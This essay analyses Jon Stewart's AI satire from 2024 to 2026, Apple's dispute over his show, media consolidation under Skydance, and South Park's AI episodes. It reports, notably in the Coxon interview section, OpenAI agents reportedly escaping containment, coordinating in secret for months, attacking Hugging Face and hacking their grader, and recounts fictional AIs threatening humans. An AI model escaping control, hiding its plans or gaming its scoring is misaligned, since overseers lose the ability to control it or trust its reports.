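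Cutting between conflicting clips works best when both show the same person, because one of the statements must then be false, insincere or out of date. Stewart's main contrast in 2024 was looser. He set promises from some people in the industry against admissions from others, and treated them all as one salesman who said one thing in public and another in private. The promises and admissions also don't strictly contradict each other, since a system that could do a biologist's work well enough to cure diseases could also put biologists out of work.

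| What Stewart cut together | What viewers could fairly conclude | What the clips can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cures for all diseases, then help with toast | The products of 2024 fell far short of the promises | Whether later products would keep them |
| Life without drudgery, then "the tax of more people" | Some promoters saw AI as a way to employ fewer people | Whether AI could do the work, and how many jobs would go |
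| Officials who don't understand AI | Those officials were unprepared | Whether others in government knew more |
| Six presidents promising retraining | Politicians had reached for the same answer for decades | Whether the retraining worked |

The bottom row is perhaps the weakest, although it may have been the funniest to watch. Repeating a promise makes it sound empty, but to show that it was empty, Stewart would have needed figures on what happened to the workers who retrained, and a supercut has no room for those.

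The monologue also contained a contradiction. The toast joke works because AI seems useless, but the warning about jobs makes sense only if AI is good enough to replace people. The A.V. Club's reviewer held both views, calling AI a "glorified auto-correct" that does nothing better than a human while resenting the plan to replace workers with it. Both can be true, because a company may replace a good employee with a bad program if the program is cheap enough. Both can also be true if AI improves, and it did. The toast joke, like the one about the printer that can't find the wifi, was based on what technology could do at the time, so viewers who remembered only the toast joke would have had a poor idea of what was coming.

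### The forecast about jobs

Stewart was much more alarmed outside his show. Berger (2024), in *Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI*, reported his comments that June on Matthew Belloni's podcast, *The Town*. Stewart said AI was "going to decimate labor in a way we haven't seen". He compared it to the Industrial Revolution, except that the damage would take about a week once the technology "finally comes online". He suspected that the public had seen only basic versions, and that the ones companies kept confidential could probably replace 70 percent of the labour force. He added that Hollywood's development executives shouldn't assume they were safe.

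Berger gives no source for the 70 percent figure, and nobody outside the companies could check it because the products are secret. Stewart repeated the charge behind his April montage, that executives tell shareholders AI will raise productivity without the burden of labour.

"We are aiding and abetting in our own destruction," Stewart said on the podcast. He expected AI to destroy people's livelihoods, because companies were training it on their work so that it could do that work more efficiently. The remark is easy to misread in *Fortune*, which put it in the headline of an article that opens with a "potential human-aided robot takeover". Stewart thought this outcome was "not inevitable", although reining in AI would take a lot of effort. He didn't trust politicians to do it, since they had welcomed social media and then summoned its executives to explain the damage. "Everybody's Urkel,"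 he said, referring to the clumsy boy in the sitcom *Family Matters* who asks "Did I do that?" after breaking things.

Stewart returned to the subject of jobs on 6 October 2025 with Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for less harmful technology. TheTVDB's episode description, *Tristan Harris*, covers companies that put being first to market ahead of safety, and people who stop growing because they rely on AI. It also includes the claim that AI had already reduced entry-level work by 13 percent. This looks like a loose version of a result that the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had published that August. They found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, a much smaller group than all entry-level workers.

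By the end of 2026 the crash in a week hadn't happened, and nowhere near 70 percent of jobs had disappeared. There was better evidence for a slower change, in which some young people struggle to get a first job because AI already does part of the work, though it is hard to separate AI from the other reasons companies hire fewer beginners. This doesn't refute Stewart, who gave no date and was talking about systems that hadn't been released. He was still asking about AI and the future of work in April 2026, when he interviewed the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor on his podcast (MIT, *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart*, 2026).

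### September 2026: Claude, Pedro and a bottle of water

On 21 September 2026, a week after Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, Stewart opened with the president's decision to ban CNN, MS NOW and *Politico* from the White House, but he focused mainly on AI. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession* describes him citing a whistleblower's warning that the technology could wipe out humanity within ten years, then turning to the people who weren't bothered.

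Stewart played clips of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several Fox News personalities dismissing complaints that data centres use up resources, that AI makes workers redundant and that rogue AI has hacked into other systems. He then asked, "What if I told you the AI name wasn't Claude but Pedro?" and showed older footage of the same people angrily claiming that immigrants were invading the country and taking its resources and jobs.

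Stewart's technique was tighter than in 2024 because this time he cut between clips of the same people. They would have trouble explaining why immigrants taking jobs is an emergency but AI taking jobs is progress. However, the contrast doesn't show which reaction was wrong. Stewart clearly thinks the panic about immigrants is bigotry, and a viewer who agrees with him could reason that the panic about AI is just as empty. To rule that out, he would have to say how the two cases differ, for example that engineers can't reliably control what their AI systems do.

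He then offered a theory about why Trump was so ready to "cherish" AI. Part of it was money, since the president had invested in the industry. The other part, Stewart joked, was that Trump was AI himself: "He's not supporting AI. He's AI!" He compared Trump to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" who had malfunctioned during an interview and started speaking Mandarin. He showed Trump saying he needed a lot of water, as data centres do, struggling to open a bottle of it, and slurring and juddering through a series of speeches.

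It's a good joke about Trump, and it works whether or not AI is dangerous. Trump had answered the extinction argument partly by attacking the people who made it, and Stewart responded with a personal attack of his own. The loudest reaction of the night was to an even more personal line about Trump's children, which upset the audience more than the possibility of human extinction had. Foutch (2026), in *Jon Stewart Pauses After He Mocks Trump's Relationship With His Kids*, reported that the audience groaned so much that Stewart stopped to remark on how bad they felt.

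### 5 October 2026: letting the companies police themselves

Two weeks later Stewart attacked the White House accord. He began with a new version of his 2024 montage, according to The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction*. The heads of companies including Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia freely predicted the end of poverty, disease and drudgery. In the clips between these, they stammered over what would happen to people's jobs or to people themselves.

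Here the contrast in how the executives talk suggests that they have rehearsed one answer and don't have the other. That may be true, but their delivery is unreliable evidence, because an honest person can stammer over a hard question and a practised liar usually doesn't.

Trump had told reporters the week before that the companies were "gonna self-police" and that it would work out very well. "What, did they give you millions of dollars or something?" Stewart asked the president, and then told the audience, reluctantly, "I'm being told they gave him millions of dollars." *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift* (Boyle, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who signed the accord, had given $290 million towards Trump's 2024 campaign, and that Trump had bought and sold shares in Nvidia and Microsoft. A White House spokesperson said that neither Trump nor his family could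 direct how his portfolio was invested and that there was no conflict of interest. The money gave Trump a motive to go easy on the companies, though he might have been no stricter without it.

Trump was also confident because "seriously high-IQ people" would be watching over each other. Stewart sarcastically agreed that such people always keep one another within moral and legal lines, citing the 2008 financial crisis and a photograph of Stephen Hawking from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. This was probably the monologue's most useful joke, because it rebuts the mistaken belief that clever people must be trustworthy. The extinction argument depends on a similar point about machines, that being more capable doesn't make a system better behaved, but Stewart applied the point only to the executives.

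The A.V. Club puts the risk under discussion at a "purported" 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. Stewart's central question, asked with an expletive but no joke, was why the country couldn't slow down instead of letting people with an obvious conflict of interest regulate AI. He answered with clips of Republicans warning about China. Senator Ted Cruz, who in September had called the risk "scary as hell", preferred American killer robots to Chinese ones. Stewart suggested a third option, no killer robots, and apologised in case somebody else had already thought of it.

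The line exposes a false choice, but it is incomplete as a policy, since the United States can't decide alone that no country will build dangerous AI. Amodei's plan at least included a stage for reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments. A stronger objection to Cruz, which neither Boyle nor The A.V. Club reports Stewart making, is that if a system escapes its makers' control, it hardly matters which country they come from. The argument for racing China assumes that the winner will control what it has built, which people who warn of extinction deny. The word "robots" doesn't help either. Trump had mocked the danger three weeks earlier by imagining robots marching into American cities, so the president, the senator and the comedian were now all talking about the danger as films portray it.

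The monologue turned into a sketch when Stewart was interrupted by a computer-animated Jolly, the cuddly mascot Meta had given its AI agent, Muse. Jolly pranced about and answered his objections in a squeaky voice much like Stewart's. It knew an embarrassing secret from his schooldays, and it wanted his power of attorney, saying it only wanted to make his life easier. When charm failed, it switched to the voice of a film gangster and threatened to do things the hard way and "infiltrate your water systems and launch missiles". The A.V. Club took the moral to be that humanity had given up its agency to make writing emails a little easier.

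Despite a lot of toilet humour, this is a fair picture of one way to lose control of AI. People give the mascot their secrets and their legal authority because it is convenient, so at first it doesn't have to break in anywhere. It makes threats only once it has the access to carry them out. Malice is easy to act, but the gangster voice is misleading because the extinction argument doesn't depend on malice, and a system trying to keep its access would have good reason not to reveal itself.

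### The interview with Jacob Coxon

The guest on the same episode was Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *More Sobering Than I Imagined* (Austin, 2026) reports that Stewart asked him when he had started to see the true danger of his work. Coxon pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He described them as "a group that worked together of their own accord" and said nobody had told them to do it.

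Previty (2026), in *This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined*, an article for the gossip site RadarOnline, adds details of the attack that help explain Coxon's choice. Two of OpenAI's most powerful systems escaped the virtual containment room where the company had placed them. The agents reportedly worked for about two months before anyone noticed, coordinating their plans and trying to keep them secret. They also reached a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and exposed internal credentials. OpenAI called it the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

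Stewart and Coxon then discussed what was happening behind the scenes in the industry and how much influence its best-known figures have. They debated the advantages and drawbacks of the "utopia" those figures promise. By the end, Stewart had stopped joking. He said that he was "dumbstruck" and that "this is more sobering than I imagined it to be". He was shocked by how few people in the industry had spoken up, and asked, "Ten of you? Fifteen?"

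Stewart's shock was presumably sincere, but his question rested on a mistake. The 22-word statement of 2023 alone had hundreds of signatories, including Amodei. It is rare, though, for someone to believe the warning and resign over it. Most of the insiders who say that AI could kill everyone keep building it, which is stranger than the fact that shocked Stewart and better material for a comedian. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* was more accurate on this point, despite its headline. It called Coxon's news "not-at-all breaking" and noted that he admitted he wasn't revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had publicly confirmed that Coxon was right about their beliefs.

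Neither Austin nor Previty reports that Stewart challenged Coxon's claims about the danger. Recaps of a few hundred words leave out most of a conversation, so this is weak evidence that he never did. Several of Coxon's claims warranted follow-up questions.

The phrase "of their own accord" is accurate in that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it can also suggest that they wanted to do harm. By Amodei's account, they tried to hack the grader that was scoring them, which suggests they were after a higher score. That motive is arguably more worrying than a wish to do harm, because companies routinely give AI systems scores to pursue. An interviewer who asked what the agents were after would have given viewers the third premise of the extinction argument, that systems with almost any goal have reason to grab access and influence, and a real example of it.

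Austin also recalls Coxon's claim that people inside the industry see a very real chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade. Hubinger confirmed that insiders hold this view, so it is reasonable to accept Coxon's account of what they think. Whether they are right depends on how software that can hack a company would go on to kill everyone. Sceptics such as Steven Pinker could have given Stewart plenty of questions about that.

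Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic without any vested shares, but Previty reports that he still holds equity in OpenAI. This doesn't make him dishonest, and his shares would probably lose value if governments took his advice and slowed the industry down. But Stewart had complained in his monologue about the companies' conflict of interest, so a guest's holdings were an obvious thing to ask about.

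### The same danger, before and after the break

The monologue and the interview both treated the extinction argument as serious, but in very different ways. In the monologue, Stewart assumed the danger was real and asked what sort of government would leave it to the companies. Even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would make self-regulation look reckless, so a viewer could doubt the figure of 10 to 25 percent and still laugh at the jokes. But the jokes about Trump's millions and about high-IQ people would have worked equally well if the accord had been about offshore drilling, so viewers learned almost nothing from them about why AI might be dangerous.

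In the interview, Coxon gave the audience a reason for concern by describing something that had happened to a named company in the previous few months. The interview also made the mascot's threat look less absurd in hindsight, since software getting into computers without authorisation was by then in the news. Stewart usually tests what people say against clips, as he did with the executives' statements. He had no clip to compare with Coxon's account and seems to have taken it largely on trust.

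Ideally a viewer would get both Coxon's evidence and Stewart's suspicion, but many people who followed the episode through articles would have seen only one. Boyle and The A.V. Club described the monologue, which portrayed Trump as corrupt about AI, and didn't mention Coxon. Austin and Previty described how the young researcher stunned Stewart in the interview, but left out the jokes. IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) was an exception and put the two together in its headline.

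### November 2026: a router and a tower

The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart suggests unplugging American infrastructure and plugging it in again* recounts his 16 November jokes about the official response to a weekend of outages. All air traffic in the United States had stopped the previous Friday, and banking and telecommunications had failed over the same weekend. At a press conference that opened with loud feedback, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a single router in Arkansas. When a reporter asked whether AI might have been involved, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin corrected her because Trump had decided that the government would call it "SI". Stewart imagined Mullin telling a passenger that her plane was about to crash into the Gulf of *America*.

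Stewart then turned to technology moguls' push to automate everything. He showed the investor Peter Thiel hesitating when an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure, and accused the industry of risking "existential danger" for a future that nobody needs. He said people should unplug and be human again.

This was the loosest of his arguments about AI. A reporter's question and an old router don't show that AI caused the outage, but a viewer could easily have concluded that it did. Thiel's hesitation is remarkable footage, but it concerns what one investor wants, and the extinction argument would hold even if everyone in the industry loved humanity. Stewart's last point was better. Most people who debate the danger assume the benefits are worth having and argue about how much risk to accept for them. Stewart had made fun of those benefits since the toast in 2024, and if they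 are as small as he thinks, even a slight risk is too much. But he would have to defend that view against people waiting for a cure, and he had said himself in 2024 that cures were among the promised benefits.

Two weeks later Stewart discussed Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia, eleven days after Huang had resigned amid revelations of extramarital affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy. Trump had reportedly helped to get him back. Gilmour (2026), in *‘Civilizational Jenga!’ Jon Stewart Loses It*, quotes Stewart asking why society was bending its rules "for this one company". The show answered with clips of commentators and officials saying that America couldn't act against Huang because Nvidia needed him, that it couldn't act against Nvidia because OpenAI and Anthropic needed its chips, and that if those companies failed, China would win. Stewart said that he still wasn't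 scared enough of that to let "unelected misanthropes" remake the world with a technology "we don't even" understand, and invited someone to scare him. In more clips, speakers said that the fate of humanity was at stake.

So he took the argument literally and built it on his desk. A globe stood for freedom, democracy, Cyber Monday and the future of humanity. He balanced it on miniature technology executives, "knuckleheads who want to turn your grandma into a data center", and put those on an Nvidia box, which rested on a tiny Lego figure of Huang. If all this was real, he said, these people belonged in bubble wrap, underground, until the job was done. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart attempts to get to the bottom of the NVIDIA scandal* calls it prop comedy, which is fair, but he reasons more with the props than with most of his clips. Each layer is a claim that somebody had made on television,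 and it becomes obvious how little supports them only when he stacks them. After a CNN report that Nvidia's new chips are made in Taiwan, he added a box for the island, which China claims as its territory, and knocked the whole thing over. "Did I do that?" he asked, in the voice of Steve Urkel, whom he had used in 2024 for politicians who notice the damage too late.

Stewart's line about bubble wrap tests sincerity, since people who really believed that civilisation depended on one man would behave differently. He used it on those who defend the race with China, but it applies equally to companies that warn of extinction and carry on building, which was Coxon's complaint. Such a test can show that people don't act on what they say, but their claim may still be true, and the chips do come from Taiwan.

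Stewart called the tower an "extinction level house of cards". In October he and Coxon had talked about machines that kill everyone, but in these clips humanity was at stake if America lost a race to build them. By now, regular viewers were hearing talk of extinction almost as often from people who wanted to speed up AI development as from people who wanted to slow it down.

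## Who can stop a joke: Stewart's dispute with Apple and the owners of comedy shows

Jon Stewart had to change employers before he could perform his April 2024 AI monologue. He hosted *The Problem With Jon Stewart* on Apple TV+ from September 2021 to October 2023, and he says Apple refused to let him do similar material there. Apple has kept quiet about the dispute, so the account comes from Stewart's later statements and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

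### The end of *The Problem*

Each hour-long episode of *The Problem* covered one subject. According to Cult of Mac's *Jon Stewart reveals what really ended his Apple TV+ show*, Stewart thought of *The Daily Show* as covering the weather, meaning the day's events, and wanted the new programme to look at the climate behind them. He covered globalisation, gun control and gender identity, so Apple had put up with a fair amount of controversy.

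On Thursday 19 October 2023, *The New York Times* reported that *The Problem With Jon Stewart* was ending because of "creative differences". Pixel Envy's blog post *‘The Problem With Jon Stewart’ Is Ending* reproduces the main passages. Two of the paper's unnamed sources said that Stewart and Apple's executives had disagreed over topics and guests. A person who knew about a staff meeting that day said Stewart had told his team that possible topics related to China and AI worried the executives. One source also expected more disagreements as the 2024 presidential campaign intensified. Stewart was due to start taping a third season within weeks, according to *Apple reportedly cancels Jon Stewart’s Apple TV+ show* (Morris, 2023).

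The newspaper's reporting on AI relied on one person's account of what Stewart had said about the executives' views. Stewart was in a position to know those views, and he later said something similar on air. But "concern" could mean anything from a ban to a request to see the script first.

*The Hollywood Reporter*'s sources said Apple told Stewart that the two sides needed to be "aligned" on the show's topics. They said he balked at being "hamstrung", Apple threatened to cancel the series, and he walked away. Next TV's *Jon Stewart Walks Away From Apple TV Plus Series 'The Problem'* summarised Apple's demand as a call for some editorial oversight.

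Members of Congress took up the story within a month. On 15 November the Republican Mike Gallagher and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. The committee published the full letter in *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Seek Info From Apple on Cancellation of Show* (2023). Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi accepted that a company may decide what suits its streaming service, but they didn't want a foreign power influencing the decision. They asked for a briefing by 15 December and a public promise that content critical of China was welcome on Apple's services. They mentioned AI only when quoting the *Times*. Apple didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Apple cancelled Jon Stewart's show, and now lawmakers want to know* (Turner and Gurman, 2023). Neither side seems to have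 said publicly whether the briefing took place.

Stewart began giving his own account of the dispute in February 2024, around his return to *The Daily Show*. He said he had wanted somewhere to unload his thoughts during the election season, but Apple "didn't want me to say things that might get me in trouble" (Fortune, 2024), a complaint that could apply to almost any subject.

Stewart was more specific on 1 April 2024, when his guest was Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law. He told her that he had wanted to interview her while he worked for Apple. "They literally said, 'Please don't talk to her,'" he recalled, according to AllSides' *Comedian Jon Stewart says Apple asked him not to interview FTC Chair* (2024). Morris quotes him as saying that Apple wouldn't let him do "even that dumb thing we just did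 in the first act on AI", referring to the monologue he had just performed, which was mostly about lost jobs and inflated promises. He asked why the company was so afraid of having these conversations in public. Khan answered that it showed one of the dangers of concentration, but she was reacting to his story and couldn't confirm it.

Morris also mentions that the Justice Department and 16 states were suing Apple for monopolising the smartphone market. That lawsuit probably doesn't explain Apple's dislike of Khan as a guest, because the FTC wasn't part of the case and the government sued only in March 2024, months after Stewart's show had ended.

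In June 2024, Stewart said on the podcast *The Town* that the trouble began in the second season with an argument about prices, not AI. He had interviewed Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary who favoured using interest rates to fight inflation even if people lost their jobs. Stewart blamed corporate profits instead. Summers asked whether he thought Apple was gouging its customers, and Stewart said of course he did. The studio audience loved it. Stewart said Apple's executives then came to his dressing room looking as if a factory had exploded, and asked whether he was going to use that part. They argued about it for a couple of weeks before the exchange aired, according to The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart talks about breaking things off with Apple*.

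The third season caused a bigger dispute. When Apple's people learned about the episodes he was planning, Stewart realised he couldn't make them as intended and that "everything was going to be a fight". He still refused to call this censorship. Cult of Mac reports that he said anyone who works for a corporation can do what he wants until the owner thinks it will hurt "their beer sales", and that Apple was well within its rights.

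Stewart was less forgiving in May 2026, when a fan of his podcast asked whether he had ever been fired. Tim Cook was accompanying President Trump to China at the time. Stewart said that Apple had made it "untenable" to continue and then fired him. He immediately corrected himself, saying in remarks quoted by The Daily Beast that Apple hadn't really fired him but had told him he would have to disown everything he held dear to work there, "and, so I left". He compared it to walking out of an abusive relationship, and complained that it was hard to get over Apple when all the breakup songs were on its technology.

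### Where the accounts disagree

Some reporters wrote that Apple had cancelled the show and others that Stewart had quit. The most detailed accounts, from *The Hollywood Reporter*'s sources in 2023 and Stewart himself in 2026, are broadly consistent. Apple set a condition for continuing, Stewart wouldn't accept it, and there was no third season. He left a job that Apple was threatening to end anyway, so commentators who say Apple "fired" him are simplifying only slightly.

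Morris wrote that Stewart had wanted Khan on his television programme, but Stewart told Khan he had wanted "to have you on a podcast". *The Problem* had a companion podcast, so Stewart's account is probably right. If so, Apple's caution extended to a cheaper and less visible product than the show.

Apple declined to comment to the *Times*, according to the news site Rappler. It also gave no comment to Morris when Stewart made his accusation about AI. In June 2024 the technology writer M.G. Siegler predicted that Apple would never comment, in a post titled *The Problem Was Jon Stewart*. Companies often refuse to discuss why a show ended, so the silence isn't an admission. But outsiders can't tell whether executives rejected AI as a subject, disliked one script, or had an objection that Stewart left out.

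### AI, China or a small audience

Apple had business reasons to be nervous about both topics in the *Times* report. In August 2023 Cook had told investors that AI and machine learning were "integral to virtually every product that we build", according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by HKFP, a Hong Kong news site. Cook had also called Apple's relationship with China "symbiotic", and he visited the country the month the show ended.

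| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | The unnamed source in 2023, then Stewart on air in 2024 | Nobody has published or described a rejected script |
| China | The same unnamed source, and Apple's dependence on Chinese factories | It relies heavily on motive |
| Criticism of Apple | Stewart's account of the Summers interview | The exchange aired in the end |
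| A small audience | Far fewer YouTube viewers than John Oliver had | Apple doesn't publish its viewing figures |

Stewart's testimony supports AI more than China as the topic behind the dispute, but China gave Apple the stronger motive. Hollywood studios want to sell films in China, but Apple, as Pixel Envy points out, also needs factories there to make most of its products. An angry Chinese government could have seriously harmed Apple, and it's harder to see how a few jokes about AI would have hurt the company. Apple had no rival to ChatGPT on sale in 2023, and the best-known executives Stewart mocked in April 2024 ran Google and Meta.

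Pixel Envy is skeptical of the *Times* report. One of its three reporters, Tripp Mickle, had earlier co-written a story about Apple's aversion to sex, violence and swearing in its programmes, and Apple has since released several series with plenty of all three. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's anonymous claims, but it doesn't affect what Stewart later said under his own name.

The show's popularity is harder to judge. Apple TV+ reportedly had just under 20 million subscribers in September 2023. Pixel Envy found that *The Problem* had 1.27 million subscribers on YouTube, where its most popular video had four million views. John Oliver's *Last Week Tonight* had more than nine million subscribers and a video with 41 million views. On TikTok, though, Stewart's show had 897,000 followers to Oliver's 132,000. Weak ratings could explain why Apple was willing to lose the show, but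 not why it would ask Stewart not to talk to Khan. Siegler suspects that Apple might have tolerated him if the programme had been more successful, which seems right.

My best guess would be that AI was one of several subjects Apple didn't want to argue about.

The Summers episode suggests that Apple's executives became nervous about quite small things, but there is too little evidence to say that Apple ended the show to suppress a warning about AI.

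There is no public evidence that the dispute involved material about extinction. The only public description of the blocked AI material is Stewart's comparison of it to his April monologue, which covered misinformation, hype, lost jobs and badly informed officials. He was preparing the third season in the year the 22-word statement on extinction was published, so a script could have mentioned extinction, but neither he nor the unnamed sources said that one did.

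If Apple wanted to keep such jokes from the public, it didn't succeed for long. Stewart performed the monologue less than six months after his show ended, and Apple's refusal became news. By then he also had a better platform in *The Daily Show*, which Siegler wrote was "doing huge ratings again". *The Problem* had never drawn such ratings for Apple.

The public knows about Stewart's blocked material because he had another show on which to complain. Few comedians have that option. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote in their letter that a famous host might find another streaming service but that an aspiring comedian would face much bleaker prospects. Their concern was China, but the point applies equally to AI. When an executive quietly drops a junior writer's sketch, there may be nothing to report, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

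### The Ellisons buy three of the shows

On *The Town*, Stewart contrasted Apple with Comedy Central, which had become known for provocative programmes like *South Park*. Such a channel has a commercial reason to tolerate offensive jokes, whereas Apple mainly sells other things. Stewart said that working for Amazon, Apple or "now these new conglomerates" involved "a different calculus".

Comedy Central has since become part of a new conglomerate. David Ellison's company Skydance bought its owner, Paramount, for $8 billion in 2025. On 6 October 2026, the day after Stewart interviewed Jacob Coxon, Ellison completed the purchase of HBO's parent, Warner Bros. Discovery. Grantham-Philips put the price at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt, in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026). The combined company, now called Skydance, owns the channels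 that broadcast *The Daily Show*, *Last Week Tonight* and *South Park*, whose creators have their own AI company. *Saturday Night Live* remains with NBC.

The family's main interest in AI comes through David's father, Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, a software company that also rents computing power to AI companies. In January 2025 he appeared at the White House with Sam Altman to announce Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI. He also agreed to guarantee billions of dollars of the financing for the Warner deal, according to Fischer (2026), in *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*. A law that slowed AI development could therefore reduce the fortune that helped pay for HBO. This is a more direct conflict of interest than Apple had in 2023, because Oracle's customers include companies competing to build the most powerful AI systems.

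The Ellisons are also close to Trump, and critics worry about political pressure at least as much as about AI. They often cite Stephen Colbert. CBS cancelled his *Late Show* in July 2025, days after he described Paramount's payment to settle a lawsuit by Trump as a "bribe". The timing looks bad, but the joke was about the president rather than technology, Skydance hadn't yet taken over Paramount, and CBS called the decision purely financial.

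Skydance agreed to create a "News Editorial Independence Board" to settle a lawsuit by several states over the Warner deal. Grantham-Philips reports that critics doubt it will achieve much, since Ellison will have ample say over who sits on it. The board is meant to protect journalists and seems to offer nothing to a comedian whose segment an executive dislikes.

### How Oliver and Stewart have treated their new owner

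In June 2026, while the Warner deal was still pending, Oliver criticised CBS after the veteran correspondent Scott Pelley was pushed out (The Daily Beast, *John Oliver Knocks Future Bosses for Firing Scott Pelley*). In August he told *The Hollywood Reporter* that he had no idea what the merger would bring and that his plan was "total denial".

On 20 September, John Oliver joked about David Ellison in his main story, which was about the insurer UnitedHealth. Discussing a family that had paid $95,000 out of pocket for a child's treatment, Oliver said that wealthy parents can't be the system for getting health care, even if they are apparently the system for getting put in charge of HBO. Ortiz (2026) quotes the line in *John Oliver Calls Out 'Soon-to-Be Business Daddy' David Ellison*. On 11 October, in his first episode after the takeover, Oliver said he was thrilled to join the Skydance family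 and hoped its owners were happy with their purchase. He added, "We're never gonna change!", according to Boykin-Patterson (2026) in *Trump Nemesis Has Tough Message for Trumpy Hollywood Mogul*.

All three of Oliver's main segments on AI aired before Ellison owned HBO, and he hasn't made another since, but this isn't evidence of interference. By 20 September, more than two weeks before the takeover, he had already passed over Coxon's resignation in favour of health insurance. Oliver is unlikely to have been trying to please his future owner, whom he insulted in the same episode. The chatbot segment of April 2026 is even better evidence of his independence. Paramount and Warner had signed their merger agreement by late February, so Oliver knew who was likely to buy HBO when he attacked Altman, Larry Ellison's partner in Stargate.

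Stewart had been working for Ellison for more than a year when he mocked the White House's AI accord and interviewed Coxon on 5 October. He had repeatedly made fun of Ellison and wondered whether he would lose his job over it (Boykin-Patterson, 2026, *Jon Stewart Makes Major Announcement on His ‘Daily Show’ Future*). Two weeks after the Coxon interview, Comedy Central announced that he would host and executive produce the show through 2028 (Cobb, 2026, *Jon Stewart Will Continue Hosting 'The Daily Show' Through 2028*). In November he attacked technology moguls again and built his tower out of Nvidia, OpenAI and the rest of the industry. An owner who wanted to stop jokes about the dangers of AI would probably not have renewed his contract.

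This is decent evidence that Stewart can mock AI companies, but much weaker evidence that he or Oliver could make a long, researched piece about Oracle. Late-night hosts have teased their owners for decades, and tolerating it makes an owner look good. An explainer about Oracle's contracts with AI companies would be a harder test because it could cost the family money. Even then, a request to drop a subject might stay private for a long time. Stewart didn't tell the public that Apple had refused to let him cover AI until he was back at Comedy Central.

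Skydance's debts may threaten researched comedy more than its owner's opinions do. Fischer puts the debts at $87.5 billion and reports that people in the industry expect many job cuts. An explainer like Oliver's needs researchers to find clips and check claims, so a smaller staff would find it harder to cover a technical subject like AI, even if no executive objected to the script. *John Oliver Jokes He Uses 'Last Week Tonight' Studio* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that in October Oliver pretended to be running a second business from his set on weekdays in case the new owners cut his budget.

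## Satire by plot: South Park's AI episodes

*South Park* now has the same owner as *The Daily Show* and *Last Week Tonight*, but Trey Parker and Matt Stone can't play clips of executives embarrassing themselves. Instead, they invent a situation, put a schoolboy or his father in it and follow the consequences. They show who they think is responsible for AI's harms mostly through which character gets arrested, loses his farm or has to admit what he did.

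South Park has satirized AI through its plots in at least seven episodes. Since 2023, the show has shifted blame, unevenly, from the people who use AI to the people who own it.

| Episode | What the AI does | Who takes most of the blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Funnybot" (2011) | Tries to destroy the world as a joke | The robot and the government that built it |
| "Deep Learning" (March 2023) | Writes homework and love messages | Users who hide it |
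| "Joining the Panderverse" (October 2023) | Replaces office workers | Graduates who can't mend anything |
| "Sickofancy" (August 2025) | Praises every idea | The man who believes it |
| "Sora Not Sorry" (November 2025) | Makes fake videos | Children, a billionaire and the video tool |
| "Billionaire Weenietown" (September 2026) | Uses up the electricity | Billionaires |
| "City Endings" (November 2026) | Uses up the electricity | Billionaires and the mayor |

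### A robot with one goal

Parker wrote a plot about AI and human extinction long before ChatGPT. In "Funnybot", first broadcast on 4 May 2011, Jimmy, one of the pupils, hosts a comedy awards show at school, where the Germans win the prize for the least funny people. The German government takes the pupils hostage and unveils a robot comedian to prove that Germans are funny. Funnybot becomes a star, and famous human comedians beg the boys to stop it before it ruins them. During one performance it fires on its audience with built-in cannons. It then decides that destroying the world would be the ultimate joke, connects to the American and Russian defence computers, and arms both countries' nuclear missiles.

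The boys can't disconnect Funnybot because a defensive field surrounds it, so they give it a comedy award. Accepting such an award means taking comedy seriously, which isn't funny, and the contradiction overloads Funnybot's circuits. By the end of the episode, Funnybot agrees that comedy is for humans. Barack Obama announces that the greatest threat to mankind is gone, referring to the filmmaker Tyler Perry, whom the boys have buried under concrete.

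The plot is a fair sketch of the second and third premises of the extinction argument. Funnybot hates nobody, but it pursues the goal its makers gave it in a way they hadn't intended, and gathers weapons as it does so. Parker took the robot's manner from the Daleks of *Doctor Who* and its defeat by a logical riddle from an old *Star Trek* episode, but a riddle is no guide to stopping a real system. About 2.6 million people watched the first broadcast in 2011, when they had little reason to take it as anything but a spoof of old science fiction. That was more than five times the Comedy Central audience for "Deep Learning" in 2023. Parker wrote that episode after real AI products had arrived, and it deals with their use for homework.

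### "Deep Learning": everybody cheats

"Deep Learning" aired on 8 March 2023, ten days after John Oliver's first long segment on AI. Stan's classmate Clyde has been sending his girlfriend, Bebe, tender text messages, while Stan's girlfriend, Wendy, gets only a thumbs-up from him. Clyde confides that ChatGPT writes his messages, and Stan starts using it to text Wendy while he does other things. Wendy is delighted, but when she asks Stan about something he has supposedly written, he can't answer honestly.

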